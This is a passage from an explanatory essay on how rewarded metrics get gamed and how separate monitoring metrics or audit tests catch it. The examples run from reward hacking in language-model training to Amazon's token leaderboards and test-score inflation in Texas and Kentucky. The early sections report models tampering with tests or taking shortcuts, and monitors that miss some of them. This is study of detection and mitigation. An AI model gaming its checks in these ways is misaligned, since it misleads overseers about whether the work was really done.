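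Later work has kept the multipliers and addressed their weaknesses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximizing helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit. One successor replaces the limit on average harm with one that must hold with high confidence.

Another weakness, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged, is that the mathematics guarantees good behaviour only on average over the course of training. A model that swung between hacking 0% and 10% of the time would average 5%, but the developer has to release one version, which could hack 10% of the time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment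 via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the final version.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that multipliers can interfere with one another in GRPO, which divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If the designer adds up rewards and penalties first, raising λ for one constraint changes that spread, which changes the influence of every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues instead rescaled each reward and penalty separately before adding them. Models then kept to the constraints better in a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, with no loss of performance on the task.

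A fixed penalty can work as well as an adjustable multiplier. Beigi and colleagues compared a model before and after training to infer its learned objective, then identified the features most active in known cases of reward hacking. Limiting those features with an adjustable multiplier cut the gap between the reward model's score and true quality from 1.86 to 0.45. A fixed penalty on the same features cut it to 0.41, though someone had to choose the penalty's size.

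### Why not reward the true outcome?

All these methods need either some access to the true outcome or a reliable detector. In Countdown-Code, setting p to 1 would make the reward the true outcome. Rewarding the test seems pointless if a designer can tell real solutions from fake ones.

The objection is correct for the number puzzles. A few lines of code can check an answer against the original numbers, and a designer who wanted correct answers would reward those that pass this check and keep the test where the model couldn't edit it. Khalifa and colleagues withheld the true outcome from training only to study hacking.

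Elsewhere, checking the true outcome every time may take too many resources. Filtering the worked examples meant checking about 16,000 of them once, whereas rewarding the true outcome would have meant checking more than 100,000 attempts during training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba argues more broadly that automatic tests take few resources but cover little of what a user wants, AI judges cover more but models learn to fool them, and expert reviewers are reliable but can't review attempts at the scale that training needs.

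Comparing files before and after an attempt shows whether the model tampered with them, but not whether its answer is right. If a designer rewarded only the absence of tampering, a model that did nothing would get full marks. The test gives the model a reason to solve the problem, and the file comparison makes one way of faking a solution less rewarding.

The Qwen team used this combination to train a model to fix real software. A monitor checked the record of each attempt and penalized shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. Across three benchmarks, solutions that passed using a shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the monitored model would have seemed worse on test results alone. Solutions counted as clean if they passed and the monitor found no shortcut, so the clean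 figures include any shortcuts it missed.

The main weakness of detectors is that they work best on hacks somebody has already seen. The Qwen team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to its monitor, and Beigi and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Filtering out examples of hacking doesn't always prevent it either. Two models in Countdown-Code learned to hack without any examples to copy.

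*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that needs no detector during training. It penalizes the model for changing how it predicts the words of the task description, but leaves its answers unrestricted. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. A developer using it on a new task would still need a way to check the true outcome to know whether it worked.

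## Actionable targets and monitoring metrics

A designer who rewards one number usually needs a second to check whether the reward is working. The rewarded number should be an *actionable target*, which people can raise by doing the work the designer wants. They need to see it change soon after they change what they do, or they can't learn from it. The second number is a *monitoring metric*, which the designer watches to learn whether the work serves the goal. It should measure the goal as directly as possible, and nobody's reward should depend on it. It can respond slowly, because nobody has to act on it from day to day.

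The service firm could pay its salespeople for contracts that last a year and monitor how many customers renew for a second. Renewals depend on the technicians' service as well as on the sale, so they would be a poor target for salespeople. A fall in renewals would still warn the firm that something was wrong. Manheim compares such a warning to noise from a car engine, which rarely identifies the fault but is very useful for noticing that there is one.

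### Timing and control

Managers often divide metrics into leading indicators, which change before the result they care about, and lagging indicators, which change with it or after it. They also distinguish inputs, such as hours worked, from outcomes, such as sales. Commoncog's case study *Amazon’s Category Expansion* treats leading indicators as the same thing as inputs that staff can control. Leading indicators and controllable inputs often overlap, but a designer who assumes they always do will choose some bad targets.

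| Number at the service firm | Timing | Kind | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts at local companies | Leading | Neither input nor outcome | Monitoring |
| Hours spent visiting customers | Leading | Input | Either |
| Contracts that last a year | Lagging | Outcome | Target |
| Renewals for a second year | Lagging | Outcome | Monitoring |

Job cuts may predict cancellations months ahead, but no salesperson can prevent the cuts. The number of contracts that last a year is a lagging outcome. A salesperson can still raise it by selling carefully, but the wait makes it less actionable than a faster metric. Whether a metric should be a target or only be monitored also depends on whose work the firm is judging. Renewals could reasonably be a target for a chief executive, who is responsible for both sales and service.

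### The argument for two numbers

The case for keeping the roles apart has four steps:

1. A reward steers people only if they can affect the number it depends on.
2. The numbers they can affect are seldom the goal itself.
3. Rewarding such a number weakens its link with the goal.
4. The designer therefore has to check the link with a number that carries no reward.

The claim about control is nearly true by definition, but control comes in degrees. A bonus based on car sales gives the team that designs the doors little reason to work differently. People may also have more control over what gets recorded than over the result, so a target that changes quickly in response to their work may change even faster in response to false data. The European loan officers, for example, retyped applicants' debts.

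People seldom control the goal itself, but some targets, such as vaccinations given or loans repaid, are close to it. A second metric is less useful for these targets. The claim that rewarding a target weakens its link with the goal is the least certain of the four, because a large trial in India found a target that kept this link.

### Paying teachers to attend

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010), in *Incentives Work*, studied small village schools in Rajasthan run by a charity, Seva Mandir. Each school had one teacher, so it closed whenever the teacher stayed away. The charity gave teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. The teacher's monthly pay in rupees was

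500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10),

where d is the number of days that counted, including holidays and training days. A teacher with 20 such days earned 1,000 rupees (about $23), the same as the fixed salary at 56 comparison schools.

A separate team made one unannounced visit a month to every school. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time at the camera schools and 42% of the time at the others. The researchers also used the visits to check the photographs. The two records agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days that had both. On another 13%, the visitor found the school open but the photographs didn't qualify, so the teacher lost credit for the day. The teacher was missing during the visit but present in the photographs taken before and after it on only 4% of the days.

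Pupils benefited from the rise in teacher attendance. Teachers did not seem to compensate by doing less in the classroom, since visitors found them teaching just as often at the camera schools as at the others. Children at the camera schools received about 30% more days of instruction. After a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Pay depended only on attendance, so teachers had no financial reason to drill pupils for these tests.

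The pay formula also allowed a test of the claim about control. A teacher who had attended only 5 days by late in the month could no longer exceed 10, so attending more that month added nothing to their pay. In one estimate, teachers who had fallen this far behind were 46 percentage points more likely to attend when a new month began. There was no similar increase among teachers already earning the daily bonus.

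The effect lasted, though it may have shrunk. In visits about four years after the cameras arrived, attendance was 72% at the camera schools and 61% at the others.

In Manheim's example, a school that rewards students for coming to class may raise attendance, but nobody learns more if the extra students sleep or disrupt the lesson. In Rajasthan, by contrast, a school opened when its teacher arrived. Coming to work was also the hard part of the job, because it meant giving up other earnings or time at home, while teaching a familiar routine took little extra effort. One teacher told the researchers that he planned the day's activities on the walk to school. The easiest way to meet the target therefore achieved much of the goal. If the teachers had already been attending and their lessons had been poor, the same bonus would probably not have helped the children learn.

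### Amazon's stock metric

Amazon fared worse when it expanded beyond books, as former executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr describe in their book *Working Backwards*, which Commoncog quotes. The company thought a wider selection of products would increase sales, so it asked its retail teams to increase the number of product pages on the site. The teams added thousands, some by signing up with distributors, who had long product lists but charged more than manufacturers. Sales did not rise, and the warehouses filled with products that few people wanted.

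Managers then revised the metric three times.

| Version of the metric | What a team no longer gained by adding |
|---|---|
| Number of product pages | |
| Number of times customers viewed the pages | Products that nobody looked at |
| Percentage of views for which the product was in stock | Popular products it couldn't supply |
| Percentage of views for which the product was in stock and ready for two-day delivery | Products it could supply only slowly |

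Each revision added a condition, so the final version was a qualified target built into a single number. Bryar explains why the company weighted products by views instead of sales. Suppose customers look at a popular kettle 800 times and an obscure one 200 times, and only the obscure one is in stock. The score weighted by views is 20%. If it were weighted by sales, a team would improve its figures by running out of its best product, because the popular kettle would soon have no sales and therefore no weight, and the score would be 100%.

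Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, worried that the final version was too narrow, but Jeff Wilke, another executive, persuaded him to try it. Bryar says that sales did increase when teams raised the percentage. This is weaker evidence than the trial in India, because Amazon had no comparison group and its sales could have grown for many other reasons. The failure of the page count is easier to believe, because the unsold stock was visible. Teams could still game the final version by removing the pages of products that are hard to stock.

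### Whether the check must be unrewarded

Sales worked as Amazon's monitoring metric even though its managers presumably cared a great deal about sales and may have earned more when they rose. This makes the last step of the argument too strong as it stands. A check has to be hard to corrupt, and removing the reward is only one way to achieve that. Another is to use a result that somebody else controls. A retail team can't record a sale unless a customer pays. (A team could still buy sales with reckless discounts, so Amazon also had to watch its costs.)

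Removing the reward from a check matters most when people could easily change the result without doing better work. The visitors in Rajasthan noted whether the teacher was talking to the class and whether there was writing on the blackboard. If the charity had paid for writing on the blackboard, teachers would have learned to leave some there whether or not they had taught.

A monitoring metric is worth collecting only if it affects somebody's decisions, and those decisions should be about the target rather than the people working toward it. When sales failed to rise, Amazon's leaders changed the target metric, and Bryar thought the category managers were not at fault because they had done what the company asked. It is hard, though, to convince people that a monitoring metric will never affect them.

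### Counting tokens

In 2026 several technology companies counted the tokens of text each employee's AI tools processed. At Meta, an employee built a ranking of more than 85,000 people that awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, calculates that the top user's tokens for one month could have cost $1.4 million at list prices.

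Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and internal rankings tracked how many tokens people used. The company told staff that usage would not count in performance reviews. Some employees still ran AI agents on pointless tasks to raise their totals, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. One employee told the newspaper that managers were looking at the figures anyway.

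On 29 May Amazon shut down KiroRank, a ranking that employees had built. The company told Fortune (2026) that it counted tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and that it discouraged using the counts to measure developers' productivity. So Amazon described the token count as a monitoring metric, but some employees were treating it as a target.

Rankings can change behaviour even when no money is attached, because some people enjoy winning and others fear coming last. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes a Microsoft engineer who had no interest in reaching the top but didn't want to be seen as using too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes that nobody would use. At Salesforce, developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aimed for 5% above last month's average, spending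 would rise by about 80% in a year without any change in the work.

Usage is a sensible target for a while if the goal is for people to try a tool. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, notes that about 30% of developers trust AI's output little or not at all, and that a team can't benefit from tools it hasn't adopted. But a developer can try a tool with a few thousand tokens, and the rankings gave credit for billions. A weekly-use target like Amazon's is also easy to game, but asking one pointless question a week costs almost nothing.

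### Why people doubt a promise

An employee can mostly believe a company's promise not to penalize low usage and still inflate their usage count. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a manager will hold low usage against them, which would cost them a $10,000 bonus. The expected loss is $500. If it takes an hour to set up an agent that runs pointless tasks, and the engineer values that hour at $60, inflating the count is worthwhile. The chance of losing the bonus would have to fall below 0.6% before it wasn't. The company pays for the tokens, so their cost doesn't enter the engineer's calculation.

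Amazon's engineers also had reason to distrust official statements about AI. In May 2025, Jacobs reported in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that using AI was optional in theory, but engineers said they needed it to meet output goals that affected their reviews. That pressure would explain real use better than pointless use, which doesn't help anyone finish a project. But it may have taught engineers that those statements did not fully describe how managers would judge them.

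In October 2026 Amazon published a memo calling token counts a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo also said usage figures correlate well with outputs that matter, and allowed people to use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. An engineer who had inflated their count in May as a precaution could fairly have concluded that doing so was sensible.

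### Making a promise credible

A promise is most convincing when the employer would find it hard to break. In Rajasthan, a different organisation carried out the unannounced visits, and every teacher signed a consent form stating that the researchers would not share the results with the charity. Teachers at the comparison schools kept missing 42% of days despite monthly visits, so they evidently didn't worry much about being caught, though Duflo and colleagues can't rule out that the visits raised attendance a little. An employer can do something similar by having an outside firm survey a random sample of customers and report only totals.

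Reporting by group helps for the same reason. Conaway recommends measuring tokens by team, application or use case, and considers individual scores harmful. This protects individual engineers better than it protects their manager, who may feel judged by the team's total and pass the pressure on to them.

Manheim suggests using performance measures to find out who is excelling and who is falling behind, so that the strong can mentor the weak. Anonymous metrics make this impossible. Shopify kept the names but changed how it responds to high figures. It renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are working on. Gergely thinks this would have exposed anyone who was using tokens just for show. Amazon's memo similarly encourages managers to ask the lightest users why they use AI so little, and to check whether the heaviest users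 are producing more. These conversations make pointless use riskier, but they also confirm to everyone that managers are monitoring their usage.

A promise may also fail because someone else finds a use for the number. Manheim's example is England's phonics check, a reading test for children in their second year of school. Its developers designed it to identify children who might struggle with reading, but it soon became a way of judging teachers and schools. Similarly, insurers in the United States use psychiatric diagnoses to decide what to pay for. If an insurer covers treatment for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety, a clinician has a reason to record panic disorder for a patient who couldn't otherwise afford care. The people who wrote the diagnostic criteria had promised nothing about insurance and couldn't prevent this.

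### Reviewing and retiring a metric

Even a good target can stop working as people learn new ways to game it. Manheim recommends scheduling routine reviews and deciding in advance what would trigger an earlier one. Amazon's leaders compare targets with results every Wednesday, and Commoncog reports that they drop a target if it stops improving the results they want. Even with weekly reviews, Amazon took a little over a year to get from counting pages to its final stock metric.

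A smaller organisation can't learn much from a weekly review, because its monitoring metrics are too noisy. Suppose the service firm surveys 400 customers each quarter, and about 80% say the service matches what the salesperson promised. Two such surveys could differ by five percentage points through chance alone. The firm might hold a full review once a year, and an earlier one if commissions rise by 10% while the survey figure falls by six points or more. A fall of that size would justify calling some customers to find out whether salespeople were gaming the target or the service itself had got worse.

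The firm should write these rules before it starts paying, while nobody has a stake in them. Later, the salespeople who earn the most under the target will want to keep it, and the managers who introduced it may too, because, like Goodhart's authorities, they want to show success. When the firm retires a target, it should honour contracts already signed under the old rules. Otherwise salespeople will expect it to break its next promise too.

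Companies should drop some targets once they have succeeded. Shopify's ranking seems to have encouraged developers to experiment in 2025, when the tools were weaker and fewer people used them. Once nearly everyone uses a tool, a company gains little by rewarding further use, though it may still want to count tokens to control its costs. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) reports that each Microsoft division has had a token budget since July. A budget discourages waste, but it could also lead a division to avoid useful work that needs many tokens, so Microsoft now has to watch for underuse.

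A replacement target needs as much scrutiny as the original. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon replaced KiroRank with "normalized deployments". A deployment puts new code into use, which is closer to what the company wants than a token is. But if the measure gives equal credit for every deployment, an engineer can raise their score by splitting one change into three. Conaway suggests also tracking how much code developers later have to rework, which would help show whether the extra deployments were worth making.

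## Separate tests in education

Derek Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that one testing system can't be used both to judge schools and to measure whether pupils are learning more, as England used its exams. If he is right, a school system that rewards test scores also needs an *audit test*, a separate test with no stakes that shows whether gains on the rewarded test are real.

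### Why one test can't do both jobs

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, asks how to tell whether Chicago's fifth graders of 2012 were better at mathematics than those of 2011. If the two tests had no questions in common, and nobody had tried the questions on other pupils, a higher average in 2012 could mean that the pupils knew more or that the test was easier. Test developers therefore repeat some questions, or try new ones beforehand to learn how hard they are. In many systems, at least 20% of the questions come from the previous year's test.

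Repeating old questions gives teachers a reason to get hold of past tests and drill pupils on the answers. Suppose pupils in both years can answer 60% of ordinary questions, but this year's teachers have drilled them on the fifth of the test that repeats old questions, and they get 80% of those right. Their average on the whole test is 64%. The developers assume that a repeated question is as hard as it was last year, so they conclude that this year's pupils are much better. Because the pupils still got only 60% of the new questions right, the developers conclude that those questions are harder and adjust the scores upwards. Drilling on a fifth of the questions has inflated the score for the whole test.

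A careful developer might notice that only the repeated questions had become easier, but that check fails if teachers have coached pupils for a style that all the questions share. Developers prefer question styles that gave consistent results in trials, and they write guidelines so that each year's questions resemble the last. The Hamilton Project's *New Assessments for Improved Accountability* (2011), which summarises Neal's proposal, mentions pupils in New Jersey who had learned to add numbers stacked vertically but did badly on another test that set out similar sums in a line.

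Neal's best illustration is the licensing exam for American accountants. The pass rate for its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the section's content and format stayed roughly the same. In 2011 the accountants' institute changed the format but not the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. College teaching is very unlikely to have worsened that quickly. Neal's explanation is that companies selling preparation courses had taught candidates tactics for the old format. This fits the figures, but he had no direct evidence of what candidates did differently.

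Coaching may not matter much to the institute. If nearly all candidates take the courses, the best accountants probably still pass, and the candidates bear the cost. In a school, however, coaching takes time from the lessons that rewarding test scores is supposed to improve. Neal concludes that a test for rewarding teachers should change its questions and formats every year. But without repeated or pre-tested questions, its results can't show whether achievement has risen.

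### Two systems and pay by rank

Neal would therefore run two systems. A conventional test, with a steady format and no consequences for teachers, would track achievement over time. He would use a second test only to judge teachers. It would cover a published curriculum, but its developers would vary the formats, use few or no multiple-choice questions and never repeat a question. They couldn't put its scores on the same scale from year to year, but wouldn't need to, because teachers' pay would depend only on how their pupils ranked.

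Neal worked out the ranking method with another economist, Gadi Barlevy. They compare each pupil with others who had similar earlier results, backgrounds and classmates. The pupil's percentile score is the share of that comparison group who did no better at the end of the year. All the teachers who taught the subject to a year group get the same score, the average of its pupils' percentile scores, so that colleagues don't have to compete with one another. Here is an invented example with three pupils from one school.

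| Pupil | Earlier results | Score this year | Five similar pupils elsewhere | Share who did no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Weak | 42 | 30, 35, 38, 41, 50 | 80% |
| Ben | Average | 58 | 52, 57, 61, 64, 70 | 40% |
| Cara | Strong | 85 | 78, 80, 84, 88, 90 | 60% |

The teachers' score is 60, so they would share $3,000 if the state paid $50 a point. Ana has the lowest mark but adds the most to their pay, and there is no pass mark to make one pupil's progress worth more than another's. The payment would have been the same if a harder test had lowered everyone's score by ten points, or if better teaching everywhere had raised everyone's score by ten. Neal still needs the conventional test to detect that kind of improvement.

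Ranking also protects the budget. Officials can set a fixed standard so low that they pay nearly everyone, but they can't put every school above average. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, notes that this makes relative schemes harder to manipulate, though he knew of none operating on a large scale. Ranking doesn't prevent coaching, however. If the questions were predictable, the teachers who coached most would rank highest, so the scheme depends on test developers finding new ways to ask about the same material.

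Questions that haven't been tried out beforehand measure each pupil less precisely. Neal accepts this because a teacher's score averages over many pupils, but luck would still affect small schools' scores. If all schools taught equally well, a year group of 25 would typically score about six points above or below 50 by chance, and a year group of 100 about three.

People usually object to a second test because it takes money and class time. The Hamilton Project reports that two groups of states each asked for about $150 million to develop new tests, and expected to spend $15 to $50 per pupil to run them. At those rates, testing 500,000 pupils would cost a state $7.5 million to $25 million a year. The Hamilton Project expects the new tests to be given in addition to the existing ones. It suggests that good questions would make the extra hours worthwhile for pupils, but gives no evidence for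 this.

A state could save most of the extra time by giving the conventional test only to a sample. About 3,000 pupils from 100 schools would normally be enough to show whether a large gain on the rewarded test was real. Even at $50 each, testing them would cost only $150,000, plus the cost of writing the test. But a state that wants to tell parents how their own child is doing would have to keep testing everyone.

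### A bonus trial in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a randomised trial that had both a rewarded test and an unrewarded one. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 of 100 primary schools in western Kenya. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. They went to teachers at the schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, on the district government's exams. A pupil who missed an exam received a very low mark, so that schools had no reason to leave out weak pupils. The charity also gave pupils at all 100 schools its own exam, which did not affect the prizes.

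The table compares the two groups of schools in the second year, when teachers understood the scheme better. Test scores are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference at schools offered prizes |
|---|---|
| Score on the formula for prizes | +0.22 |
| Score on the government exams | +0.14 |
| Score on the charity's exams | −0.02 |
| Pupils taking the government exams | +7 percentage points |
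| Exam preparation sessions offered | +7 percentage points |
| Teacher attendance | No detectable difference |

Most of the improvement on the formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. A pupil who missed the exams was given about 13 marks on average, whereas one who sat them scored about 38. Bringing in another 7% of pupils therefore added about 1.8 marks to a school's average, or 0.14 standard deviations. Higher marks among those who sat the exams added only 0.08 standard deviations. The penalty for absence stopped schools leaving pupils out, but the dropout rate didn't change, so the extra candidates were children who would have been enrolled anyway.

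Teachers had been missing about a fifth of school days, and the prizes didn't change that or lead them to set more homework. In Rajasthan, where the charity paid for attendance itself, absence halved. Pupils at the prize schools gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. Preparation sessions taught them never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered, which helped on the government exams because nearly all of them were multiple choice. In the year after the prizes ended, the two groups' scores on the formula were about the same.

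The estimates in the table are imprecise enough that the difference between the two exams, +0.14 against −0.02, could be due to chance, and Glewwe and colleagues can't rule out moderate gains in real learning. The evidence for coaching comes more from the other results, nearly all of which support it. In a similar trial in India, attendance didn't improve either and teachers again held more preparation sessions, but pupils also did better on unfamiliar kinds of question and in subjects that earned no bonus. A government that saw only the rewarded scores couldn't have distinguished the two outcomes.

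### Kentucky and Texas

The United States already had an audit test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which dates from the 1960s, when states began to attach rewards and penalties to their own tests. NAEP has reported results for individual states since 1990 (Wise, 1999, *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading*). It tests samples of pupils, and the results have no consequences for them, their teachers or their schools.

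In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test that decided rewards for schools. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that fourth graders' reading scores on it rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to move an average pupil to about the 77th percentile. Reading scores on NAEP did not rise. Daniel Koretz later estimated that the whole programme produced gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the rewarded test and much smaller gains on a test without rewards.

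*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Koretz and Sheila Barron, is one of several studies that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as gains on NAEP.

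Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP did rise between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that they rose only because the state had excluded more pupils with disabilities from the sample. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher checked this by looking at how similar pupils had done on the state's own reading test, and found that the gain was as large as first reported. NAEP provided the evidence that the early scores were badly inflated, and also that Kentucky's pupils seem to have become better readers a few years later.

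Texas had such large gains on its state test that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own classes. The state published the questions each year, and the next year's were very similar. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading improved by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP it improved by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for minority pupils, much as it did in the rest of the country.

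The two tests also showed opposite trends in inequality. On the state test, the gap between black and white pupils shrank to about half the size of the gap on NAEP. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading grew slightly between 1994 and 1998, when it was about one standard deviation. A state that trusted its own test would have wrongly believed that the gap was closing. Part of the difference between the tests may have arisen because the state test was too easy for some of the strongest pupils, whose scores had no room to rise.

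Part of the Texas miracle was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than in the country as a whole, though the gains on the state test were larger still. *RAND versus RAND*, an Education Next article, describes the confusion when Klein's team published its paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, soon after another RAND team had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. The two findings are compatible because a state's students can improve, but by less than its own test scores imply.

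Klein's team gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on the team's mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.02. The sample was small and not representative of Texas, so this result is a reason to test more schools, but it doesn't show how wrong the state's school rankings were.

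### What a gap between tests can mean

Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. This makes an audit test a poor measure of what they know at any one time, but it matters less for trends. If low effort lowers scores by five points every year, the gain from one year to the next is still right. Klein and colleagues rely on this argument. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, agree that comparing trends reduces the problem, but point out that some of it may remain because effort can change too. The trial in Kenya is less open to this objection because both groups took the charity's exam in the same year and had equally little to gain from it.

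A gap could also arise because the tests cover different material. If Texas's curriculum emphasised fractions and NAEP emphasised geometry, Texas pupils could make real progress that wouldn't show up in their NAEP scores. Klein and colleagues accept that a gap doesn't prove the state test wrong, but doubt that reading and mathematics could differ so much between Texas and everywhere else. Better evidence comes from cases where the material stayed the same and only the format changed, such as the accountants' exam and the New Jersey sums.

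Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways in which preparing for a test inflates scores. First, teachers may spend more time on the topics the test covers and less on the rest. Pupils then know more about a tested topic such as fractions, but their score no longer shows how good they are at mathematics in general. The second way is coaching, in which pupils learn some incidental feature of the test and may not understand even the topic it covers. Both can produce the same gap between scores on two tests, so telling them apart requires looking at individual questions.

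### Audit questions inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting audit questions in the rewarded test itself. Questions about Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a preparation book for the Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise two common sets of sides, 3-4-5 and 5-12-13. A pupil who has done this can answer the usual question without understanding the theorem. An audit question could give the two shorter sides as 4 and 7 and let pupils use a calculator to find the third, about 8.06. Other audit questions could cover parts of the curriculum that the test normally leaves out.

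A lower score on the audit question may only mean that the question is harder. Suppose 80% of pupils at one school answer the usual question correctly and 45% answer the audit question correctly, while at another school the figures are 75% and 65%. The first school's drop of 35 points, compared with 10 at the second, suggests that its pupils have learned the pattern instead of the theorem.

New York State let researchers add audit questions to its tests after its eighth-grade mathematics scores had risen nearly seven times as much as its NAEP scores. State officials had publicly admitted that the results were misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable. In three pilot studies, Koretz and colleagues compared pupils' results on audit questions and ordinary ones. In many of the trials, the gap was larger where earlier research suggests more coaching, such as among pupils who had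 just missed the pass mark the year before and at schools with more poverty, but several others showed no such pattern. In one study, the researchers could add no more than four audit questions to each version of the test, which made even real differences hard to detect.

When audit questions are part of the real test, pupils answer them on the same day and with the same reason to try, and the state doesn't have to find a second set of schools or schedule another test. But teachers who see last year's audit questions can coach for those too, so developers would have to keep writing new ones. States have shown little interest. Nonpartisan Education Review, which is critical of Koretz, quotes his 2020 remark that proposals like this one and Barlevy and Neal's "have not affected practice".

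### The national assessment and state pass marks

NAEP therefore remains the main check on state results. Every two years it tests samples of fourth and eighth graders from every state in reading and mathematics. The 2024 results came out in January 2025, and the 2026 results are due early in 2027.

Federal statisticians also use NAEP to compare how demanding the states' pass marks are. If 60% of a state's fourth graders pass its reading test, the statisticians find the NAEP score that 60% of the state's fourth graders reach. If that score is 215, and the pass rate later rises to 75% while the state's NAEP results stay the same, the matching score falls to about 200. Either the state has made its test easier to pass or teachers have become better at preparing pupils for it, but the NAEP results show no additional learning.

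Several states have recently changed their pass marks. Wisconsin did so in 2024, and the share of pupils who met its standard in reading rose from about 39% to about 48%. Officials warned that the two figures weren't comparable. On NAEP that year, about 31% of Wisconsin's fourth graders reached the "proficient" level in reading, slightly fewer than in 2022. The legislature passed a bill to tie the state's pass marks to NAEP's, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025. Oklahoma also lowered its pass marks in 2024 and went back to stricter ones in 2025.

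Lowering a pass mark isn't necessarily gaming. When Illinois did it in 2025, officials argued that many pupils who were ready for college had failed under the old standard. NAEP's "proficient" level is deliberately demanding and doesn't mean that a pupil is working at grade level, so a state with a higher pass rate on its own test hasn't necessarily set its standard too low. Comparing the two rates over time is more useful, because a state can change its own pass mark but not NAEP's.

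An independent check also depends on continued funding. In March 2025 the federal Education Department dismissed nearly all the staff of the statistics agency that runs NAEP, though the state tests for 2026 stayed on schedule.

Publishing NAEP results gives states a reason to want higher scores, since governors take credit for gains and opponents use declines against them. A state can raise its average without better teaching by excluding weak pupils from the sample or making them repeat a grade. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities in the 1990s while the country as a whole excluded fewer, and that more of its pupils repeated a grade or dropped out. Even the state's modest NAEP gains may therefore overstate its pupils' progress. Anyone who uses NAEP to check a state's results should also look at its rates of exclusion, grade repetition and dropout.

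Schools gain less from coaching pupils for NAEP. Outsiders choose which schools take part, class teachers don't give the test, and each pupil sees only some of the questions. A head teacher could spend lesson time preparing pupils for the test, and the school might never be chosen to take it. Even if it were, NAEP doesn't publish results for individual schools.

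## Separate evaluations in machine learning

A machine learning model can answer every question in its training data correctly and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and use it to test what the model has really learned. They were using this kind of audit decades before today's language models existed.

### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a hospital wants a program that recognises skin cancer, and has 12,000 labelled photographs. Its researchers train many versions of the program on 10,000 of them, the *training data*. They compare the versions on another 1,000, the *validation data*, and keep the best one. They use the last 1,000, the *test data*, to estimate how well that version will do with new patients.

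Accuracy on the training data is a target, because training adjusts the program to raise it. Validation accuracy also becomes a target once the researchers use it to choose a version of the program. Test accuracy is a monitoring metric only while nobody uses it to choose anything. A test that isn't used in training or selection is called a *held-out evaluation*.

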